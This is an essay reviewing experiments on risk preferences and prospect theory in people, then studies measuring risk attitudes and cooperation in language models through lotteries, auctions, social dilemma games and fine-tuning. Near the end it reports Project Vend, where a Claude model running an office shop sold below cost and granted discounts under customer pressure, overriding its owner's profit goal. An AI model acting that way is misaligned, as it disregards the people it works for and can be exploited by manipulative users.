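In experiments with money, people typically value a 10 percent chance of $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at less than its average of $22.50. They will also pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90 percent chance. Economists call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains them mainly by probability weighting. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

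Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing. In the lottery, the subject was paid the contents of one randomly chosen box. In what Oprea calls the deterministic mirror, the subject was paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain.

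Subjects valued the lottery and the mirror by choosing between the boxes and a series of fixed dollar amounts. A subject's taste for or against risk can affect the value of the lottery, but the mirror is worth $22.50, so a subject who would take $18 for it is giving up money. Mirrors directly create a task in which everyone who wants money should be guided by the average, which is what lottery tickets were supposed to do.

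The subjects misjudged the mirrors much as they did the lotteries. They overvalued the 10 percent mirror, undervalued the 90 percent one, and reversed the pattern for losses. To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked how much subjects would have to win in half of the boxes to accept a loss of $10 in the other half. Someone who requires $16 would turn down a gain of $14. Turning down the lottery at that price avoids an even chance of losing $10, but turning down the mirror gives up a certain $2.

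| Subjects | Fourfold pattern in mirrors, as a share of its size in lotteries | Loss aversion in mirrors, as a share of its size in lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 184 people online | 97% | 80% |
| 113 students, with payments five times as large | 82% | 54% |

The students also showed a much weaker fourfold pattern than the online subjects in both kinds of task, so either skill or larger payments reduced it. When Oprea simplified the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100, the results hardly changed. He suggests that subjects were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem, not struggling with the sums.

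Subjects who departed further from the average in mirrors also departed further in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Oprea classified 59 percent of the online subjects as showing the usual patterns at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. Only 14 percent showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as subjects would if the patterns purely reflected preferences about risk. Changing how subjects stated their values, from a list of dollar amounts to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

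### The dispute over comprehension

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Before each set of tasks, Oprea's subjects had answered four questions about 100 boxes, half containing $16 and half empty. Three quarters made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or near their true worth, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

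In a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21 percent of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more than a 90 percent chance. In earlier experiments, about 3 percent did. Even the subjects who made no errors on the questions gave incoherent answers 12.4 percent of the time.

Such answers matter because random choices can produce the fourfold pattern. On a list that runs from $0 to $25, random answers average $12.50. If a fifth of subjects answer at random and the rest answer correctly, the average value is $4.50 for the 10 percent mirror, which is worth $2.50, and $20.50 for the 90 percent mirror, which is worth $22.50, although the medians are still correct.

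In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among subjects who made no errors, the mean valuations of the mirrors still differed significantly from their true worth in every task, in the direction of prospect theory. About three quarters of all deviations went in that direction, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong.

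This does not rule out random answers. On the same $0 to $25 list, a random answer errs in the direction prospect theory predicts 90 percent of the time when the chance is 10 or 90 percent, and 75 percent of the time when it is 25 or 75 percent. Carelessness could also produce the correlation, since a subject who doesn't think about mirrors probably doesn't think about lotteries either.

Oprea's defense of the questions is stronger. He included them to teach subjects the rules, and subjects had to correct each error before moving on. The error rate had fallen by more than half by the last mirror question, and only 10 percent of subjects kept giving answers that suggested they had mistaken a mirror for a lottery. Subjects who made more errors also showed stronger prospect-theory patterns in both lotteries and mirrors. Merely mistaking mirrors for lotteries should not have affected how they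 valued actual lotteries, so they seem to have put little effort into valuing either.

The two sides are closer than they appear. If people fill in the list without thinking, their lottery answers are no more informative about risk preferences than their mirror answers. It remains unclear how many people in earlier lottery experiments did this. Simonsohn's figures on incoherent answers suggest that the share was much smaller than among Oprea's subjects, so Oprea's subjects are probably a poor guide to how much of the older evidence comes from mistakes. Oprea says he never claimed that people make mistakes at the same rate in lotteries as in mirrors.

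Asking people to choose between two options avoids part of the problem, because random answers then push the result toward an even split instead of toward the pattern prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn describes such an experiment by George Wu, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries but not between mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were almost identical to choices between lotteries.

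The experiments that paid subjects the average of many draws are relevant too, because that average approaches what a mirror pays as the number of draws grows. Most of Niemeyer and colleagues' subjects behaved as if they were risk neutral when paid this way. If complexity alone had made people look cautious, averaging should have changed little. But those subjects chose between lotteries, which may be easier than putting a value on them.

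### Checking each choice

The $2 card and mirror experiments rely on the same reasoning. In both, researchers find a pattern of errors in a task with a correct answer, then attribute a similar pattern in ordinary choices to the same errors. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning through a series of experiments with more than 4,000 subjects.

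In the main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff, about equally often, so a risk-neutral person would take it about half the time. The riskless version replaced the gamble with a certain payment equal to its average, written as a formula such as 0.8 × 30. Subjects also filled in a table for each option with the chance and size of every payment, which showed whether they had understood that choice.

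Subjects who filled in the tables before choosing made a mistake in 11 percent of the tables for risky choices. They took the sure sum 74 percent of the time overall, 75 percent when their tables were correct and 67 percent when they were not. They were more cautious when they had read the options correctly, so misreading can't explain their caution.

The experiment also tested the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a sure sum to a larger but only likely one switch to the larger sum when both become much less likely. Subjects chose the safer option 15 percentage points more often in the original choices than in the versions with reduced chances. The difference was also 15 points when the tables were correct, but 8 points when they were not.

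Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small sums and the common ratio effect. In the riskless choices, both patterns became much weaker when the researchers excluded subjects who had not realised that there was no risk, or made the lack of risk more obvious. After further tests, they attributed what remained to causes that do not imply mistakes in the risky choices. These results weaken the general argument for drawing conclusions about lotteries from mirrors, although the experiment did not study the fourfold pattern.

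In the riskless choices, where one payment was always larger, Bernheim and colleagues found that the tables failed to identify a substantial share of the wrong choices. Some subjects could evidently describe both options correctly and still choose the smaller payment. A person may likewise understand a lottery and then choose carelessly, so the results don't show how many of the cautious choices came from careful thought.

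Asking subjects how confident they feel doesn't separate misunderstanding from preference. People in these experiments often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off, or because they liked both options about equally, and neither is a sign of a mistake.

### Tickets and refusals

The Heidelberg students who passed up the best chance of the prize made an error, as do students who misprice the $2 card. But the result doesn't show that people who are cautious with money are also mistaken. Bernheim and colleagues' results suggest that many of them understand the gamble they are turning down.

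To check whether students understand the tickets, an experimenter could ask them to write down their overall chance of winning with each lottery before they choose. A student who writes 44 percent for one lottery and 40 percent for another, and then takes the second, has understood the chances and must have some other reason for the choice. If most students got the chances wrong, better instructions might make the procedure work. Danz and colleagues gave students similar help with stated beliefs, in the form of a calculator, but it removed only about a quarter of the wrong reports.

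Refusals in ultimatum games are harder to blame on confusion than contributions to a shared fund, because a responder offered $2 out of $10 only has to compare $2 with nothing. An experimenter could still check for confusion by having a program make the offer, with nobody keeping the other $8. A responder who refuses $2 from a person but accepts it from the program is objecting to the division, while one who refuses both may have misread the rules.

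Refusals almost disappeared in the experiment with very large stakes. This is some evidence that responders were weighing fairness against money, because responders who were confidently wrong about the rules should have kept refusing. However, the larger sums may also have made careless responders read the rules again.

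## Assigning risk attitudes to a language model

Lottery tickets failed to make many people risk neutral because those people treated the tickets as money. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might do better, since it can easily do the arithmetic that the Heidelberg students seem to have skipped. But nobody can pay a model in the ordinary sense, and it may have a trained disposition, which is a tendency it acquired in training before the experiment. Trained dispositions, which commonly include caution about gambles, are the counterpart of people's homegrown motives.

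### Reading scores as preferences

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. In the usual setting, if token A has a score of a and token B has a score of b, the odds of A against B are

exp(a − b) to 1

Equal scores make the two tokens equally likely. A gap of 3 makes A about 20 times as likely as B.

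*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that economists have long used the same formula for human choices, with utilities in place of scores. Economists have to infer utilities from people's choices, but researchers can read a model's scores directly if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set in training.

The shared formula does not make the scores utilities. After "The capital of France is", a model scores "Paris" much higher than "Rome", but nobody would call that a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the scores behave as utilities should.

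They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of spread), and to answer with one letter. They read the scores of seven models and estimated preferences from repeated answers for the other five. They then fitted the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. A risk-neutral chooser has a β of zero.

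Suppose the safer portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 20, and the riskier one returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 40. The riskier one is better for anyone with a β below about 0.0046. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. After correcting for the order of the options, the estimates imply that Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio about 65 percent of the time and Ministral would choose the safer one about 70 percent of the time.

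That correction matters because several models gave almost all the probability to one letter even when both letters described the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because the portfolios are identical. But their appendix shows that, among the seven models whose scores they could read, position also decided 14 percent of the choices between a safer portfolio and a riskier one with a higher return. It decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was both safer and higher-returning. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, similarly found that some smaller models choosing between hotel rooms consistently picked the first one, whatever it offered.

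The models were also sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, but it did for every model. For the two Claude models, the typical change was about as large as going from even odds to 3 to 1.

For some models, the measured risk attitude depends on both the model and the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list, the β of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk neutral. The estimate for Google's Gemma 4 hardly changed.

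### One-word answers and larger stakes

A model that must answer with one letter cannot write out its reasoning first. When Buchanan and Foster let four models do so, β fell for two and rose for two, and the position bias became stronger in all four. These were small models, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested newer models and generally let them reason before answering. Of 54 models, 29 passed checks of calculation and consistency. The researchers asked the models whether the user should take a gamble or a sure sum. When the gamble was a chance of winning $10, many models treated the question as a math problem, and 14 of the 29 scored exactly as someone would who always picks the higher average payoff.

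The models became cautious when the prizes ranged from $1,000 to $1 billion, valuing the gambles at 32 percent less than their average payoff. Individual models ranged from 5 to 51 percent below. They were giving advice, so they may have been cautious on the user's behalf. A person with modest savings would be sensible to take a sure $30,000 over a 1 percent chance of $10 million.

A model's answers to a survey about risk-taking predicted how risky its advice was on everyday dilemmas such as changing careers, but its caution about lotteries did not. An experimenter who successfully assigns a model a risk attitude in lotteries therefore can't assume that it will carry over to other decisions.

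### Training a model to a target

Buchanan and Foster also tried to assign risk attitudes by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) toward a β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and another toward 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap in scores that the target β implied, then trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to that value.

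On portfolio pairs held out of training, the two copies had estimated βs of 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but their reported standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, which leave both targets just outside. The misses make little practical difference. In the example above, the estimates imply that the original model would take the riskier portfolio 44 percent of the time, the nearly risk-neutral copy more than 99 percent, and the other copy about half.

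The compact list also brought β close to zero, but it would have raised the original model's share of risky choices only from 44 to 53 percent. With that wording, the scores depended so little on the portfolios' merits that the model chose almost at random. When β is near zero, risk does not count against a portfolio, but the model may still fail to pick the higher return reliably.

An earlier version of the nearly risk-neutral copy had about the right β, but its choices were still inconsistent. It favored one position and reacted strongly to irrelevant alternatives. Both problems became smaller after Buchanan and Foster added penalties for them to the training. They tested the final copies only on more portfolio choices, so it is unknown whether the assigned attitudes would hold with a different kind of gamble or a long chain of reasoning.

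### Instructions, tickets and fine-tuning

It is much easier to tell a model what attitude to adopt. An instruction does not change the model's weights, and it affects the model's answers only while it remains in the prompt, the text that the model is responding to.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions with assigned values and told each model that its top priority was to maximise expected profit, which is an instruction to be risk neutral. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the risk-neutral bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually bid more, as people do. Of their bids that missed the benchmark by more than 2 percent, between 86 and 98 percent were too high.

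These bids are more likely to be mistakes than risk aversion that the instruction failed to remove. GPT-4o and Gemini usually bid too little in second-price auctions, where attitudes to risk should not affect the best bid. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, received the same instruction, and all its first-price bids were within 2 percent of the benchmark. It may have worked out the right bid or used a memorized textbook formula. Either way, an instruction alone may be enough for a model that can find the risk-neutral bid.

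Other attitudes may be harder to assign in words. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) describes an experiment in which models set the reserve price in an auction, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. An instruction to seek risk raised the reserve price, but an instruction to avoid risk left it close to where it was without any instruction, perhaps because the models were already cautious. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the demographic details of survey participants in four cities and asked the models to predict their choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants had made. Describing a person did not reliably replace the default attitude, although the models were asked to predict choices, not to adopt an attitude to risk.

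Fine-tuning lasts longer than a prompt because it changes the model's weights, and the change remains until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights. It also requires many training examples and access to either the weights or a developer's training service. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) explores altering a model's internal activity instead, using contrasts between words such as "gamble" and "safety". This method doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the researcher stops intervening.

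A ticket scheme would change what the numbers in the question stand for, but only while the prompt describes the scheme. It would not change the model's weights or its attitude to money. The model would also have to combine two lotteries and favor a better chance of the prize, and an instruction to maximise the average requires neither. Tickets therefore have little advantage over a plain instruction as a way to get risk-neutral choices. They would be more useful for testing whether a model responds to what the numbers stand for or only to how they look.

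### A test with dollars, points and tickets

No one appears to have published a test of ticket payment on a language model. The four Heidelberg lotteries would be a good starting point. The first gives 38 for certain, and the others are coin flips between 52 and 28, between 72 and 16, and between 84 and 0. A researcher could offer them in dollars, in points with no stated use, and in tickets that each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a prize.

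Because many models maximise the average payoff when the sums are small, the researcher should also multiply every number by 1,000. The third lottery then pays $72,000 or $16,000. In the ticket version, it gives 72,000 or 16,000 tickets, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning, so the overall chances of winning stay the same.

Three explanations of the model's behavior lead to different predictions. If the model reduces the two lotteries to one and prefers a higher chance of winning, it should choose the third lottery in tickets, whatever it chooses in dollars. If it treats every unit as money out of habit, its choices in points and tickets should match those in dollars. If it is cautious in general, it should choose one of the first two lotteries in every version. The predictions in the table are for a model that, like many of those Fish and colleagues tested, is cautious only about large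 sums of money.

| Explanation | Dollars | Bare points | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Third if small, safer if large | No prediction | Third at both sizes |
| Habit | Third if small, safer if large | Same as dollars | Same as dollars |
| General caution | Contradicted by the small-dollar choices | Safer at both sizes | Safer at both sizes |

Large amounts are more informative than small ones. If a model chooses a safer lottery for thousands of dollars but the third lottery for thousands of tickets, it has responded to the conversion. With small amounts, reduction and habit both lead to the third lottery, so a researcher who used only the original amounts could mistake habit for understanding.

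Bare points need a neutral description. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value and added that people preferred one of them. The models then favored that currency, though less so when it cost them more. They favored it even when the only evidence was that people had taken 12 units of it over 11 of the other, which doesn't show which currency people like. A stray remark about how players feel about points could have a similar effect.

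The original lotteries also have two weaknesses. First, as with the students, a mildly cautious model that treats tickets as money could still pick the third lottery. Changing the second lottery to pay 56 or 30 tickets would help. Its average would be 43, still below the third lottery's 44, but a chooser who values t tickets at t raised to the power 0.8 would now take it. Second, the fourth lottery has a lower average and a wider spread than the third. An inferior option of this kind changed the odds in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, so the researcher should run the test with and without the fourth lottery, and in every order.

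The wording should also be new, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the Heidelberg experiment. When Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models scientific reports that people overweight losses, the models' choices shifted in line with the size of the reported bias. A model trained on reports that students choose the wrong lottery might likewise choose it.

Fine-tuning would allow a stricter test than is possible with people. The researcher could train one copy of a model to be risk neutral about large sums of money and another to be cautious, then offer the tickets to both copies. If the copies reduce the lotteries, both should choose the third one. If they treat tickets as money, their choices should differ from each other.

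### A correct answer and a wanted prize

Suppose a model calculates that the third lottery gives a 44 percent chance of the prize, notes that this is the highest chance, and chooses that lottery. If a student did the same, the experimenter could reasonably conclude that the procedure had worked, because students want €5. But the experimenter can't tell from the model's answer whether the prize influenced its choice.

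The procedure assumes that the chooser prefers the high prize. If the chooser does not care which prize it gets, every lottery is equally good and no choice is a mistake. A model might still pick the third lottery, which has the best chance of the high prize, because the question resembles an exam problem whose answer is the largest probability.

Asking the model to explain its choice would not settle this. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that in second-price auctions, laying out the possible payoffs brought models' bids closer to the best ones without a matching improvement in the short plans they wrote before bidding. Another prompt changed the plans but had no detectable effect on the bids. If plans and choices can change independently, a well-argued plan to win the prize is weak evidence that the prize affected the choice.

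The researcher could instead make the tickets give a chance of a penalty rather than a prize. A model that always picks the largest probability would still choose the third lottery, while one that took account of the outcome would choose the first, with its 38 percent chance. But a model can also choose the first lottery by applying the general rule that people avoid penalties.

Fish and colleagues leave open whether experiments on models count as paid or unpaid, since a model does not need money but may treat all its interactions as equally real. They cite Meincke and colleagues, who found that offering models tips, which were never paid, did not improve their scores on standard tests. The four lotteries can't settle this, because the model never has to give up anything else for a better chance of the prize. A stronger test would make it choose between the prize and something it is already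 inclined to do.

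## Trained dispositions against assigned payoffs in language models

Sharing games can provide a stronger test than the four lotteries, because a model with a trained disposition to be fair or helpful can act on it only by giving up points.

A model's sacrifice of points is informative only if the model has a reason to collect them. People want the money that experimenters exchange for points, but a model's only reason comes from the prompt, and researchers disagree about what to put in it. Some describe the payoffs without stating a goal, while others tell the model to score as high as possible. Under that instruction, a model that shares its points is also disobeying the prompt.

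### Sharing points without a stated goal

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models from four companies play one-off games for points. For each company, they compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. None of the prompts included an instruction to maximise anything.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each and can either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Keeping always leaves a player 100 points better off than giving, but both players end up with 200 if both give and only 100 if both keep. In the public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points to a fund that the experimenter doubles and divides equally, so a player gets back only 50 points from their own contribution. In the dictator game, the model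 divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none.

| Model | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 49.6% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 27.6% |
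| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32.1% |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Claude's cooperation changed little with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it.

Since o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than reasoning, Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step. Its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps. In one trial, its steps included ensuring its own self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned.

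Keeping everything earns the most in all three games, so a model that only maximized its own points would give nothing as dictator. Yet every model gave away more than a quarter on average, including DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the other two games. A tendency to avoid unequal outcomes fits this pattern better than a general tendency to give, which should produce more giving in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner receives two points for each point given. In that game, a model that gives to a partner who keeps ends up with nothing while the partner has 300, whereas a dictator can choose an equal split.

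Another possibility is that DeepSeek-R1 is imitating published results. Its average gift is close to the 28.3 percent that Engel found for people, but its answers varied little across trials, while human dictators vary much more and many give nothing. A model that had learned the average from published studies might offer that amount nearly every time, though the match may be a coincidence.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also gave the models no goal. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. A copy could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not.

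OpenAI's o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 (70B) never contributed that little. But reasoning did not always reduce contributions. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning setting from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although they ran the high setting only once.

Some of the sharing may come from a mistake. Llama's stated reason for one contribution of all 20 tokens was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is a game-form misconception. If all seven copies are in one group, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Llama's explanation also cited possible rewards from other members, which could make a large contribution worthwhile. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent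 Interaction* (2026), the same model's stated aim was to maximise its gain, but it put $50 of its $100 into a two-player fund that returned 65 cents per dollar.

As with people, asking the model which choice would earn it the most points would help reveal this mistake.

### Sharing despite an instruction to maximise

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) told each model that its goal was to maximise its personal payoff. Three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large then played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each copy could contribute 10 points, and the researchers multiplied the total by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split the result equally among the three copies. Even with the largest multiplier, a contribution of 10 returned only 9.67 to the contributor.

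The models nevertheless contributed roughly 40 to 60 percent of the time at first, and less often as the game went on. They also contributed more when a larger multiplier reduced the points they lost by contributing. A dislike of free riding would explain this, but so would an attempt to encourage the others to contribute in later rounds, which could earn more points overall.

The researchers had also given the models cooperative or selfish personalities. Models told they were selfish contributed about 2 percent of the time or less. Huynh and colleagues interpret Claude's few contributions in this group as a sign of social tendencies from its training, though occasional random answers could also explain them. The cooperative personality conflicted with the goal the models were given, so contributions by cooperative models may show only which instruction they followed. Testing for a trained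 disposition would require a group with the goal and no personality.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the wording of a repeated prisoner's dilemma but kept the payoffs the same. Models cooperated more when the instructions used moral language than when they used game-theory language. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a pair of prompts that differ in this way. One gives the options as "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other gives them as cooperating fairly with the other person or exploiting that person for personal gain. Both prompts end by telling the model to maximise its total points.

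If the models had chosen options only for their points, or had followed the stated goal exactly, the options' names should not have mattered. The moral names may have triggered a trained disposition against exploiting people. They may also have acted as an extra instruction, because calling an option "exploitation" suggests that the researcher disapproves of it.

### Cooperation in the last round

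A model that only maximizes points may still cooperate in a repeated game if it predicts that the other player will cooperate in return. This reason disappears in the last round, so *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared how 25 models played at the end of ten-round games. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Defecting against a cooperative partner in round ten therefore earns 2 more points than cooperating, and the partner cannot retaliate.

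Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last round, so its earlier cooperation looks like a way to earn points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, or may simply not apply end-of-game reasoning to these choices. Affonso's other results fit a simple habit of copying the partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected. If partners cooperated in about 60 percent of ninth rounds, those two rates alone would produce 57 percent cooperation in the tenth. Asking Claude why the tenth round differs from the ninth would help show whether it had noticed the chance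 to gain 2 points.

Across all the cooperation games, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the most advanced models faced only fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played each other. But GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even after its partner had cooperated, so different opponents can't explain most of the gap. Since the payoffs were the same for every model, the difference probably comes from training. Affonso planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them on a large scale, so it is unclear how much the difference would shrink if the models were told to maximise their payoffs.

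### Multiplying the payoffs

When experimenters pay people, larger payoffs can outweigh other motives. But if a model's points have no use, multiplying them changes only the units, like counting the same money in cents instead of dollars.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scaling all the payoffs in a game changes how models play it. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation, and each had to minimise its own total penalty. If both cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games with each model at each scale.

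| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

The scale of the penalties significantly affected every model. Grok and GPT mostly defected or hesitated when the penalties were tiny, and cooperated more when they were larger. A trained liking for cooperation that had a fixed strength would have the opposite effect. Suppose cooperating is worth 3 penalty points to a model. At the original scale, defecting once against a cooperator saves 2 points, so the model cooperates. When the penalties are ten times as large, defecting saves 20, so it defects.

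At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale, and for Qwen the difference was 91 percentage points at the smallest scales.

Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but misreading the penalties as rewards would produce this reversal. If the numbers were rewards, a player would always earn more from the move that counts as cooperation (10 instead of 6 if the other player defects, and 2 instead of 0 if not), so a selfish player would choose it. A cooperative player would choose the other move, because both players get 6 when they both make it, instead of 2. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made this mistake in some Vietnamese-language games with small penalties. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also made this mistake more likely, since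 they listed penalties and then included an instruction to maximise reward.

If misreading is common, much of the measured cooperation is weak evidence of social dispositions. Asking each copy which move would lower its penalty would show how common misreading is.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language models followed the payoffs more closely. The experimenters told each model how similar the other player was to it. Under the paper's formal model, a player should switch from defecting to cooperating at 50 percent similarity, whatever the scale of the payoffs. The language models' choices fitted this prediction quite well. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10, the predicted switching point fell to 20 or 10 percent, respectively.

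A simple calculation gives the same thresholds. Suppose the other player copies your move with probability equal to the similarity, and otherwise defects. Let each player's payoff be R for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and let a lone cooperator get 0. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of R times the similarity, while defecting always yields 1. Cooperation is therefore better when the similarity is above 1/R, which is 50 percent when R is 2, 20 percent when R is 5 and 10 percent when R is 10.

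A model can cooperate with a copy of itself to earn more points. This complicates experiments in which copies play each other, even when the prompt does not mention that the players are similar.

### A shop that gave discounts

Project Vend tested a conflict between helpfulness and money in a real business. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. They told the model in its prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, that it owned a vending machine, its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers.

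According to The Decoder, the shop lost money because Claudius sold goods below cost and gave discounts. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". One of its explanations was that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude "far too willing" to please customers. *Project Vend* (2025), a commentary on how the company described the experiment, quotes this explanation but objects to the word "willing" and attributes the discounts to a statistical bias toward compliant replies. Both explanations lead to the same predictions about the shop's prices.

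A loss can also come from poor bookkeeping. Suppose an item costs the shop $3 and sells for $4. With a 30 percent discount, the price falls to $2.80 and the shop loses 20 cents. If Claudius looked up the cost, noted the loss and agreed to the discount anyway, helpfulness is a good explanation. If it never looked up the cost, it may have thought it was still making a profit. Some customers also tried to trick Claudius, and giving an item away because of a trick is different from giving it away out of kindness.

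In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software for keeping customer records and an AI "CEO" that set business goals. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. Anthropic found that weekly losses had become rare. The tendency to give money away could therefore change, but Anthropic kept adjusting the setup and expanded the project to other offices during this period, so it is unclear whether better records or firmer instructions caused the improvement.

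The shop also doesn't clearly separate obedience from helpfulness. A customer's request for a discount and the owner's request for profit are both instructions, and Claudius may have been obeying the most recent one. Anthropic could separate the two dispositions by having some customers mention that they were short of money without asking for a discount. A disposition to help would still favor a lower price, even with no request to obey.

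### Paying for a currency that people prefer

Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment with Tenits and Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value, also measured how much models would give up for a preference they could not have had before. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 first read, for instance, that people would take 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. They then chose between a sure amount and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, so the lottery always paid 10 units.

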